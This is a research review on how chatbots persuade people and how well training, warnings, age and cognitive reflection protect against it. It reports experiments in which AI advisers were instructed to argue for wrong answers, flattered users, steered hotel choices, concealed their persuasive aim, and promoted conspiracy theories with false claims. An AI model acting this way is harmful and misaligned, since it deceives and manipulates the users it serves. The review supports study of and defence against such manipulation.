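The human advisers, however, were amateurs who often knew little about the subject. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Participants may not give an adviser much credit for a right answer backed by a ridiculous reason. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat a physics teacher or an experienced salesman.

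### What feedback leaves out

After Experiment 1, participants rated two explanations for the adviser's wrong statements on a scale from 1 to 7: that it had made errors, and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. People with the always-wrong adviser rated the first 5.7 and the second 5.9. They had learned that the adviser was unreliable, but not that it was trying to mislead them. In Friestad and Wright's terms, feedback had given them agent knowledge but hardly any persuasion knowledge.

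People who think a chatbot is error-prone will check its facts, but those who think it is working for a seller will also wonder what it has left out. The participants don't seem to have become alert to tactics either. Flattery is among the best-known sales tricks, yet it was the only tactic in the AI's opening message that predicted whether people who disagreed with the AI would come to agree. This is a correlation, and the AI may have complimented people more when they were already wavering.

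People rarely get feedback in everyday life as clear as in these experiments. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application can be rejected for many reasons besides the chatbot's help with it, and nobody ever settles some historical or political questions. Commercial steering is even harder to learn from, because the chatbot may make no errors.

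Participants had only five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing for being right. People who use an assistant every day for years might learn things that students can't learn in half an hour. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help answer this. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same language model about the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they reported how far it had changed their opinion, so researchers can check whether the later conversations moved people less. But 2,644 people had registered, and those who tired of arguing with the model are probably missing from the final group.

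### Playing the part of a language model

Training could teach people what they don't learn from experience. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute tutorial called LLMimic, in which learners play a language model in training. Learners first predict the next word of a sentence, as a model does when it learns from large amounts of text. Then they imitate sample answers to questions, and finally they choose which of two acceptable replies would earn a higher reward. An on-screen score goes up or down with each choice.

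The tutorial also covers persuasion. Learners produce messages about losing weight that appeal to logic and to the speaker's credibility, and they see how a model uses emotion and personal details to persuade. Any benefit could therefore come from learning how AI works, learning about tactics, or both.

The experiment had 274 American participants. About half did the tutorial, and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked with one of three chatbots, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a specific cause, or recommended hotels in New York, favoring certain ones. The money was imaginary, but participants were told to treat the decision as real.

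| | Video | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to the charity | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Paid the chatbot that asked for money | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Chose a hotel the chatbot favored | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three together | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report that the tutorial cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded, so this doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were persuaded. After the video, 79 people were persuaded and 54 were not, which gives odds of 1.46. After the tutorial, 68 were persuaded and 73 were not, which gives odds of 0.93. That is a drop of 36%, which became 42% once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as education and experience with AI. The share of people persuaded was about 11 percentage points lower after the tutorial than after the video.

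The evidence for this effect is weak. The main analysis gives a p-value of .045, just under the usual .05 threshold, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. A second analysis of the same data gives .053, just over the threshold. None of the three drops is statistically significant by itself. The tutorial was also more engaging than the video, so some of the effect may come from people being more alert.

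The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy from 51.4 to 55.2 out of 70. But people with higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so this rise doesn't explain the effect. A possible reason is that people's ratings rose most on statements such as "I can explain how AI is trained and modeled from tons of data" and barely changed on the two about persuasion, which concern noticing when AI influences one's decisions and preventing it. Like the older questionnaire on persuasion knowledge, these statements measure people's confidence rather than their skill.

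In the same analysis, people who knew more about persuasion strategies were not reliably harder to persuade, and people with more experience of persuasion were easier to persuade. Given the questions in the study's appendix, both results are weaker evidence than they seem that knowing about persuasion doesn't help.

The study measured knowledge with a single multiple-choice question about the three most common ways to persuade people, and 61% chose the right answer, which was appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Someone can recognize a car dealer's tricks without knowing this list, and knowing it doesn't guarantee that they will notice a sales pitch. The estimate is also very imprecise, since it is compatible with anything from knowledge halving the odds of being persuaded to raising them by a third.

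Participants rated their experience on a seven-point scale, based on how often they take part in negotiation, marketing, sales and similar activities at work or in their studies. The measure therefore covers experience in persuading others, but not how often others have tried to persuade them. Each step up the scale raised the odds of being persuaded by 26%. If this holds along the whole scale, someone who always does such work has about four times the odds of someone who never does (1.26⁶ ≈ 4.0). Perhaps people who sell for a living enjoy a good pitch or spend imaginary money more freely. Practice in using persuasion tactics doesn't seem to have protected them.

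### Inoculation

Most research on teaching people to resist manipulation concerns inoculation, which warns people that someone could change their minds and gives them weakened examples of a tactic to practise resisting. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) reports that McGuire and later researchers found inoculation more effective than giving people more reasons for what they already believe. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that the protection extends to arguments the training did not cover.

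McGuire wanted to protect particular opinions. Newer versions of inoculation teach people to recognize tactics, and *Citizens Versus the Internet* describes the aim as seeing through manipulation on any topic. If this succeeded, it would be a clear case of transfer. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* describes short videos on five tactics, including scapegoating, false choices between two options, and language meant to provoke outrage. Each video warns viewers, explains what is wrong with the tactic, and shows a harmless example, such as a muddled argument from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In a field test that Komissarov describes, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw such videos as advertisements, at around five cents a view, and viewers became better at identifying manipulative content.

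Telling true from false is a harder test than identifying manipulation. Suppose people believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones before training, and 50% and 30% after it. They now fall for fewer false headlines, but the gap between the two rates is still 20 points, so they have only become more suspicious of all headlines. If they still believed 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, the gap would have grown to 30 points and they would be better judges.

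Researchers disagree about whether inoculation improves people's judgment or only makes them more suspicious. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, which found that inoculation improves judgment without making people distrust everything. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* is more cautious about a popular online game in which players spread misinformation themselves. General suspicion can look like better judgment, or hide it, depending on how believable the true and false items in a test already are. The meta-analysis draws on far more data, so inoculation probably improves judgment somewhat. But the gains can be small and narrow. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, one type of inoculation made people slightly better at judging false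 statements against climate action, but no better at judging three other kinds of statement.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues summarize five studies with 7,286 participants in which Pennycook and colleagues tested whether spotting a tactic improves judgment. Inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people recognize it, but it helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. This makes sense, because true posts can be emotional too. A furious post about a hospital that lost its patients' records may be both manipulative and accurate.

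People also have to use what they learned when nobody is testing them. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* reports studies with 3,881 participants, some of whom scrolled through an imitation social media feed. Inoculation against emotional language did not reduce their engagement with real tweets that used it. People had too much else to look at, and nobody pointed out which tweets used emotional language. Someone busy planning a holiday with a chatbot is in much the same position.

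Nearly all of this research uses headlines, posts and videos, which can't respond to the people who see them. Komissarov, who teaches courses on AI, proposes inoculating people against chatbots by letting them experience AI failures in a safe setting. He argues that a student who has trusted an invented reference and suffered for it learns more than one who has heard that chatbots invent references. He presents this as an untested idea supported by informal observations of his classes. Sagarin's experiment with the fake stockbroker is consistent with it, since students resisted only after seeing that they had been fooled. But in Jones's first experiment, most students still believed their adviser on the fifth question after watching it get four wrong.

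### Lessons beforehand and warnings during the chat

The *AI Watchdog* experiment compared inoculation with help given during the conversation. Its 150 American participants used a chatbot running GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and then to research a work presentation. At ten set points the chatbot manipulated them, for example by flattering them, claiming to have memories, or describing one hotel warmly and another in a single flat sentence. After each of these points, participants had to make a choice. They could also flag any message that seemed manipulative.

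Two groups received a briefing on the five kinds of manipulation beforehand, and members of one of these groups also wrote an example of their own. Two other groups had a cartoon dog beside the chat that barked when a separate program detected manipulation. The dog named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the message. One group could dismiss this warning, while the other had to type a reply before going on.

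| | Followed the manipulative advice | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically reliable difference. Half the participants who got no help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who got this warning. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the required reply to work best, because it makes people stop and think. They suggest that typing an answer may have used up attention that people needed to judge the advice.

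With only thirty people in each group, though, the experiment was too small to show that help during the chat is better than a lesson beforehand. The briefings lowered compliance by about 12 points and the best warning by 18, a difference that could be chance. The effects of both briefings were fairly close to statistical significance, so a larger study might well find that they work. Having people also write an example didn't visibly improve the briefing's effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that people learn more from producing manipulation than from hearing about it.

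In the table, people who had been through a briefing flagged the most messages, but people with the dismissable warning resisted best, even though they flagged hardly more than those without help. The differences in flagging could be chance, and 80% of all participants flagged nothing. The dog may have worked without teaching anyone to recognize manipulation, because a bark just before a choice is a strong hint to say no. It also barked at some ordinary messages, because its detector matched the planned manipulations only about 80% of the time. The experiment didn't measure whether people also turned down good advice after a false alarm.

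People can use a lesson in any chat, but they have to remember it while they are thinking about something else, such as hotels. A warning appears at the right moment, but only in chats where someone has installed the software, and DISARM has the same limit. Neither experiment removed the software afterwards to test whether people had become better at resisting on their own.

### How long the protection lasts

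Fan and colleagues tested their participants minutes after the tutorial, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured choices during the same session as the briefing. Neither study shows whether the lesson would still work a month later, when a chatbot recommends a hotel that the person will actually pay for. The studies of one-off warnings about AI have the same limitation.

The effects of older forms of training fade, and they fade faster without practice. Maertens and colleagues (2021) compared people who played the game about spreading misinformation with people who played Tetris. Players who were tested at regular intervals were still better than the Tetris group at doubting misleading headlines three months later. The tests apparently served as practice, because without them the effect was too small to detect after two months.

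The benefits of fraud education also fade. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) found that short online lessons made people less susceptible to investment fraud for about three months, or about six if they received a reminder halfway through. That is encouraging for so little training, but a fraudster may call years later, and people seldom sign up for reminders about a danger they think only other people face.

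Chatbots could make reminders easier to deliver, since a notice can appear where people need it. People may get used to these notices, as they do to security warnings, though research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that changing a warning's appearance slows this down. Reminders don't stop lessons about specific tactics from going out of date. A company can change its chatbot's instructions overnight, and a person who remembers last year's tactics may then watch for the wrong ones.

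## Age and persuasion by AI

Older people have had more time to learn what salespeople do, so if persuasion knowledge comes from experience, they should be harder to fool. But they may also find it harder to follow a fast talker, or to remember at the end of a call what the caller said at the start. Stories of pensioners losing their savings are mostly about how much older people lose, which is a poor guide to how easy they are to persuade.

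### Two expectations

Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014) reviewed the research on consumer fraud and found no compelling evidence that older people are defrauded more often than others. Experience could be part of the reason. General knowledge also holds up better with age than quick reasoning does. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, gave ten standard mental tests to younger and older adults in Japan. The younger group did better on nine, by a wide margin on those that required speed or spatial reasoning, but the groups' vocabulary scores did not differ reliably.

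The opposite expectation is based on those nine tests. Using persuasion knowledge takes spare attention, as the students who had to count their eye blinks showed. Someone whose memory and processing speed have declined may have too little attention to spare even without a distracting task. They may know the tactic as well as ever but not think of it until the conversation has moved on.

Older people also seem to be worse at telling when someone is lying. Ruffman and colleagues (2012) asked younger and older adults to judge whether speakers meant what they said, and the older adults made more mistakes. Their weaker ability to recognize emotions accounted for the difference. That weakness should matter less in a typed conversation with a chatbot, because there is no face or voice for anyone to read.

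Tamura and colleagues point out that older people who want to save mental effort might either ignore a chatbot's argument and keep their opinion, or let the chatbot do the thinking for them. Psychologists call the second response cognitive offloading, and another example is using a written reminder instead of relying on memory. Tamura and colleagues predicted that older people would offload their thinking to the chatbot.

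### Fraud complaints by age

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, publishes yearly figures on the fraud that people report to it. Four different things determine how much money an age group reports losing:

reported losses per person = attempts per person × share of attempts that succeed × average loss × share of losses reported

Only the second term is susceptibility. The other three can differ between age groups even if fraudsters find everyone equally easy to persuade.

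People aged 60 and over reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2025, five times as much as in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). They filed 469,597 fraud reports, of which about 123,000 (26%) involved a loss. In 2024, adults under 60 were more likely than older adults to report losing money (Fletcher, 2025, *FTC Data Insights*).

The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) notes that older people are much more likely than younger people to report a fraud that cost them nothing. This lowers the share of their reports that involve a loss, however easy they are to persuade, so a low share does not show that they see through more scams. Suppose fraudsters approach 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people, and 100 in each group lose money. Half of the victims in each group report the fraud, as do 45 of the younger people who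 lost nothing and 180 of the older ones. Then 50 of the 95 reports from younger people involve a loss (53%), compared with 50 of the 230 from older people (22%), although both groups were equally easy to defraud.

Older people consistently report much larger losses to scams. *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* (2026) gives a median reported loss in 2025 of $305 for people in their twenties, and Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (2026) gives $2,000 for people aged 80 and over. Older Americans have more savings to lose, so we would expect this difference even if they were no easier to persuade.

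A small number of very large losses also makes up most of the total. Novak reports that losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the money. Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the number of such reports at 6,769, up from 1,136 in 2020. These losses therefore averaged about $310,000, while the other losses reported by people aged 60 and over averaged less than $8,000. The fivefold rise in the total since 2020 came largely from these very large losses, and it doesn't show that the typical older person has become more gullible.

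Exposure is harder to measure, but the kinds of fraud people report suggest that it differs by age. In 2025, people aged 60 and over were about four times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, and 48% more likely to report losing money to a romance scam. In 2024, younger adults more often reported losses to online shopping and job scams, according to Fletcher. Retired people seldom apply for jobs, so they have little exposure to job scams.

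The FTC cites research in which under 5% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Fewer than half of the fraud reports the FTC receives include the person's age. It estimates that older people lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, depending on its assumptions about unreported losses.

Surveys don't depend on who chooses to complain. In a survey by AARP, an American organization for people aged 50 and over, 41% of that age group said that fraudsters had taken their money or misused their personal information, compared with 35% of adults under 50. But older people have had more years in which this could happen, and six points is a small gap if those extra years amount to decades. Novak also points out that the FTC's latest report contains no data on scams that use AI.

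### Mock scams

Researchers can hold exposure constant by running the scam themselves. Tian Lin, Natalie Ebner and colleagues (2019), in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*, recruited 100 younger and 58 older internet users for what seemed to be a study of internet use. For 21 days each of them received one fake phishing email a day, and a browser plug-in recorded whether they clicked on the link. (Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to make people click on a harmful link or hand over information.)

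Over the three weeks, 43% of participants clicked at least once, and older women were the most susceptible. Younger people fell for fewer emails as the study went on, while older people's susceptibility stayed about the same. Nobody had told either group that the emails were fake, so the younger users seem to have become warier on their own. Older users were also less aware of how susceptible they were, much like Sagarin's students, who believed that fake experts fooled only other people.

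In an earlier paper on this experiment, Oliveira and colleagues (2017) reported that emails based on scarcity, such as an offer about to expire, worked best on younger people. Older people responded most to reciprocation, in which the sender appears to do the reader a favor and then asks for something. A study that used only one of these tactics could have been misleading about which age group is easier to deceive.

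In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Lei Yu and colleagues (2023) studied 644 people whose average age was about 85. The researchers contacted them by post, email and phone on behalf of an invented government agency. About 69% never responded. Another 15% talked to the "agency" but voiced doubts, and 16% went along with it without voicing any.

The people who responded but voiced doubts scored highest on tests of thinking and financial knowledge, above those who never responded. Not answering the phone is an effective defence, but it doesn't require recognizing a persuasion tactic. Of the 203 people who did engage, 106 expressed no scepticism, so scepticism failed to protect about half of them. Yu and colleagues did not test a younger group, and forty-year-olds might have done no better.

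### ChatGPT's arguments about moral dilemmas

Tamura and colleagues compared how younger and older adults responded to arguments from an AI. They recruited 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83. Each participant judged two well-known moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley about to kill five people. In the first, pulling a switch diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate).

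Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer. They read the argument aloud and gave their judgment again. The researchers had used a late-2024 version of ChatGPT to prepare one argument for each side of each dilemma, so everyone who gave the same initial answer to a dilemma saw the same text.

| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed their judgment about the switch | 23% | 39% |
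| Reversed their judgment about the footbridge | 32% | 41% |
| Average confidence in the first answer about the switch (1 to 5) | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Had used a language model before | 84% | 12% |

Across both dilemmas, the difference in reversals between the age groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .08). Older adults moved reliably further than younger adults on the six-point scale in the switch dilemma, but not in the footbridge dilemma.

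The older participants were more likely to change their minds, even though they had been surer of their answers and confident people were generally less likely to change theirs. After the researchers adjusted for confidence, IQ and several other measures, older adults had 4.6 times the odds of reversing their judgment about the switch, compared with about 2.1 times before the adjustment. The larger figure is very uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 15.

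Age made no clear difference to how often people reversed their judgment on the footbridge dilemma. Among the older people, those who reversed had lower scores on nine of the ten mental tests than those who didn't. Across both age groups, each additional IQ point was associated with 6% lower odds of a reversal, so a person 15 points above another had roughly 60% lower odds. The switch dilemma showed no such relationship. Tamura and colleagues hadn't registered their predictions in advance, so a repeat of the experiment might not find the same pattern.

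The two age groups trusted AI about equally, and trust in AI did not predict who reversed their judgment on either dilemma. People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change their answer. Similarly, in the experiments with an AI adviser, people who were unsure of the answer were swayed most easily. People who have no argument of their own can adopt a chatbot's argument without having a high opinion of chatbots.

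The experiment can't show that the older adults were wrong to change their answers. The dilemmas have no correct answer, and reconsidering one's view after a good argument is often sensible. No group answered twice without reading an argument, so some of the reversals may have come from people near the middle of the scale who would have switched anyway. An experimenter also reminded participants of their first answer and sat with them while they read the reply aloud, so some may have changed their answers out of politeness.

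The arguments may have suited older people better. Most participants at first approved of pulling the switch, so most read an argument that it is wrong to sacrifice someone. Earlier research suggests that older people give more weight to such moral rules. If so, they may have changed their judgments more on the switch dilemma because they agreed more with what they read, and an argument from a human might have had the same effect. Participants also couldn't reply to ChatGPT, so the experiment tested a written argument more than a conversation.

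### Advertisements and emails written by AI

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 American adults two advertisements for an imaginary phone, one made by people and one by AI. Participants chose the one they preferred, then learned that one came from an AI and guessed which.

| Age | Participants | Preferred the AI advertisement | Correctly identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
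| 18–24 | 32 | 63% | 72% |
| 25–34 | 168 | 61% | 67% |
| 35–44 | 198 | 59% | 63% |
| 45–54 | 190 | 57% | 59% |
| 55–64 | 136 | 57% | 55% |
| 65 and over | 76 | 63% | 49% |

Participants' ability to spot the AI advertisement fell steadily with age, and the oldest group did no better than chance. Preference for the AI advertisement, however, hardly varied with age. Meguellati and colleagues suggest that many older participants took its polish as a sign of human care.

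The numbers are too small to establish that recognizing AI doesn't protect anyone, although that simple reading would fit the failure of the AI-identity label in the British experiment. Participants who identified the AI advertisement had chosen it 50% of the time, and those who took it for human work had chosen it 72% of the time. If that difference applied at every age, the youngest group's better detection would lower its preference for the AI advertisement by only about 5 points compared with the oldest group. With 32 people in the youngest group, chance alone could move the result by 17 points in either direction. Some people may also have guessed that the advertisement they liked less was the AI's, in which case detection had no effect on their choice.

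Preferring one of two advertisements doesn't mean that someone would buy a phone. Both were also clearly advertisements, so the experiment did not test whether older people are worse at noticing persuasion. Telling a machine's work from a person's is a new skill that decades of dealing with salespeople don't teach.

Phishing emails come closer to real harm. Heiding and colleagues (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% of them fell for one. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 5% to 17%. The rate was higher in the 21-day experiment, but that difference means little because those participants each had 21 emails to click on. The result shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people. It doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive, because Heiding and colleagues did not compare their volunteers with younger people.

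Even much larger experiments on AI persuasion are imprecise about age. The British experiment with 1,500 people could rule out an effect of the AI label larger than about two points. If researchers split the same participants into a younger and an older half and compared the label's effect in each, the margin of error for the difference would be twice as large, about four points. It would be larger still for people over 75, because any such sample includes few of them.

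Recruitment is another problem. Most research on how people interact with language models has used students or online survey respondents, as Tamura and colleagues note, and very few studies include older adults. Eighty-year-olds who fill in online surveys for money are probably more at ease with computers than most people their age, so a finding from such a study that age makes no difference may not apply to older people who have never used a chatbot.

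### Age, decline, isolation and unfamiliarity

Age could affect how easily AI persuades people only because other things change with age. These may include mental decline, isolation and unfamiliarity with the technology. The evidence is strongest for mental decline, though most of it concerns fraud by people rather than AI.

James, Boyle and Bennett (2014) studied 639 older adults without dementia, using a short questionnaire about habits that make people easy to defraud. People were more susceptible if they were older, scored lower on mental tests, had less social support, felt worse about their lives or knew less about money and health. When the researchers considered all these factors together, age, mental ability, well-being and knowledge were still linked to susceptibility, but the link with social support was weaker. The remaining effect of age could be due to changes the tests didn't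 detect.

Susceptibility to scams may be an early sign of cognitive decline. Boyle and colleagues (2019) followed 935 older people without dementia and found that those who were less alert to scams were more likely to later develop Alzheimer's disease. People can apparently become easier to deceive before they or their families notice memory problems. In the 21-day phishing experiment, Ebner and colleagues (2020) found that participants aged 75 to 89 were more susceptible if their short-term memory was weaker.

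Tamura's results support this account less clearly than they seem to. The IQ scores in the main analysis are relative to others of the same age, so the older group averaged 116 and the students 119, even though the older group did far worse on most of the tests. Holding IQ constant therefore doesn't remove the effect of aging on speed and memory, which could explain why older adults' judgments shifted more on the switch dilemma. On the footbridge dilemma, the people who reversed their judgment also had smaller vocabularies. Since people usually keep their vocabulary well into old age, some of them may have had lower scores all their lives. A single round of testing can't distinguish lifelong differences from decline, and either could make it harder to answer a chatbot's argument.

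Mental ability also doesn't guarantee that someone will recognize a scam. Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes Jane Isay, an 81-year-old former book editor who was working and living independently when a message on her computer told her to call a number about her bank account. The man who answered persuaded her to withdraw $35,000 so that thieves couldn't take it. She went to two branches of her bank to get the cash, and at the second a teller passed her a note saying that it was a scam.

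Isay's case also shows why isolation is hard to study as a personal trait. She was not a recluse, but the caller isolated her for a time by telling her not to contact the bank and to keep her phone on while she was there. The scheme failed when someone else got involved. People usually talk to a chatbot alone, so anyone can be isolated in this sense. Neither Tamura and colleagues nor Meguellati and colleagues measured how much contact their participants had with other people, so we can't tell from this evidence whether lonely people are easier for an AI to persuade.

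Unfamiliarity with language models is even harder to separate from age, because only nine of Tamura's 74 older participants had ever used one. Experience made no detectable difference to reversals, but nine people are too few to show what it does for older adults, and the question about experience grouped people who had tried ChatGPT once with daily users. If unfamiliarity is the main problem, it should fade as today's chatbot users grow old.

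The mock government scam suggests that familiarity with a technology would not be enough to protect older people. Letters and phone calls are about as familiar to an eighty-five-year-old as any technology, yet 106 people went along with an agency that did not exist. Many others of the same age ignored or questioned it, so a rule that treated everyone over 65 as easy to persuade would be wrong about most of them.

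## Cognitive reflection and persuasion by AI

Cognitive reflection is psychologists' term for the tendency to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind instead of accepting it. People who differ in this tendency can respond very differently to a chatbot. Checking may help people resist persuasion, because a customer has to pause before she can ask why the chatbot praised one hotel and said so little about another. But the chatbot can also give someone who pauses many plausible reasons to agree with it.

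### The bat and the ball

The usual measure of cognitive reflection is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Most people first think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If b is the price of the ball in dollars, the bat costs b + 1.00, so

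b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10

In one puzzle from Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. If the ball costs b dollars, then b + (b + 1) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, but 10 cents feels so right that many people never check it. The test has three puzzles of this kind, and a person's score is the number she gets right.

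*The Cognitive Reflection Test* reports that, besides reflection, the score depends a good deal on skill with numbers and skill at insight problems, which require a fresh way of looking at a question. Someone may sense that 10 cents is wrong and still be unable to work out the right price. Others already know the answer. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* points out that the bat-and-ball puzzle has appeared in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and in The New York Times, so many research volunteers may have seen it before. Some researchers therefore use newer puzzles or a longer set.

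Need for cognition differs from cognitive reflection: it is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, and researchers measure it by asking people about themselves. Someone who loves arguing about history may still give the intuitive wrong answer to a cognitive reflection puzzle, while someone who hates puzzles may check every sum out of habit. People who solve more of the puzzles tend to describe themselves as more analytical, according to *Is the cognitive reflection test a measure of both reflection and intuition?*. But the overlap is only partial, so a finding about need for cognition may not hold for cognitive reflection.

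### Headlines and phishing emails

Outside AI, researchers have tested cognitive reflection most thoroughly on news. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, Not Biased*, asked 3,446 people to judge true and false headlines. Those who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) found the false headlines less believable and were better at telling true from false. This held even for headlines that suited their own politics, so they were not simply using their reasoning skills to defend their side.

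Sultan and colleagues (2024) combined data from 31 experiments involving 11,561 Americans. People who scored higher on analytical thinking were better at distinguishing true headlines from false ones, but they were also more inclined to call any headline false. Part of their advantage in spotting false headlines therefore comes from caution, which also makes people reject some true ones.

CRT scores can't show that reflection causes better judgments, since people who are good with numbers may also know more about politics. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested the cause more directly by varying how much people could think. Participants first judged headlines quickly while holding other information in memory, then judged them again without time pressure. With time to think, they believed the false headlines less and the true ones about as much as before.

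The evidence on fraud is thinner. Helen Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) asked 224 people which of a set of emails were legitimate. People with higher CRT scores made fewer mistakes, but the relationship was modest. Those who had to answer quickly made more mistakes. The task was easier than real life in one respect, because participants knew from the question that some of the emails were fake. Someone who can spot a phishing email when asked to look for one may still click on it when busy, so the result doesn't establish that people with low CRT scores lose more money to fraud.

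### Two routes to persuasion

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who ran the 1977 experiments on warnings, later developed the elaboration likelihood model, which explains why careful thought can either prevent persuasion or help it. "Elaboration" means thinking about the content of a message. People who do a lot of it take the "central route", weighing the arguments and changing their minds if the arguments seem good. People who do little take the "peripheral route" and rely on signs such as the speaker's confidence, apparent expertise or likeability. Most messages get an amount of thought between these extremes. How much depends on whether people care about the subject and have the time, attention and knowledge to think about it.

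According to the model, the quality of an argument matters more when people think about it. In experiments, distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive and can make weak ones more persuasive, because distracted people miss an argument's merits and flaws.

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a hotel is filling up fast and that it would hate for her to miss out. If she pauses to think, she may realize that she has heard nothing about the hotel itself. Suppose instead that the chatbot gives her the hotel's distance from the station, its review scores, the price of breakfast and a comparison with four competitors. If she pauses, she may notice that the competitors are all unusually expensive, or she may find the comparison sensible and book with more conviction than someone who skimmed it.

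Persuasion knowledge doesn't always protect people from bad arguments. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, point out that people who recognize a persuasion attempt often switch to the central route, which means they examine the arguments more closely. This is a good defence only if they can tell which arguments are bad.

### When the chatbot argues with facts

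Language models persuade largely by supplying what look like facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered. The AI remained about as effective when its answers were half as long, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when a single message replaced the conversation. Its effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning. This fits the central route to persuasion, in which people weigh the arguments, better than the peripheral route, in which they respond to surface cues.

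In one version of the conspiracy experiment, participants learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and this did not noticeably weaken the effect. In the British experiment on policy opinions, disclosing the intent halved the shift, perhaps because the disclosure also revealed the chatbot's instructions to hide its aim. The topics also differed, and evidence can refute a conspiracy theory more decisively than it can settle a policy question. Only 132 people saw the disclosure in the conspiracy experiment. The researchers had planned that experiment to detect a halving of the effect, so they could have missed a smaller reduction.

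Central-route thinking leads people toward the truth only if the evidence is accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which had 1,092 participants and used a version of the model without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it.

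Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5), although the arguments for them were less accurate. An automated fact-check classified 26.5% of the relevant claims as false when the model promoted a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. A conversation contained about 13 such claims, so one that promoted a theory typically included three or four false ones. A careful reader who caught half of the false claims would still find about eleven claims that looked sound. She might stop trusting the chatbot entirely, or she might reject only the errors she caught and be persuaded by the other claims.

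Much of GPT-4o's success in raising belief in the theories seems to have come from false claims. The ordinary version raised belief by 11.9 points in the second experiment. In the third, the same model, instructed to use only accurate arguments, raised it by 4.6 points. Its success in arguing against the theories hardly changed.

People did, however, show some sensitivity to the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one. The people who moved furthest may have been those who thought hardest about the evidence, but group averages can't show whether they were.

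### Direct tests of cognitive reflection

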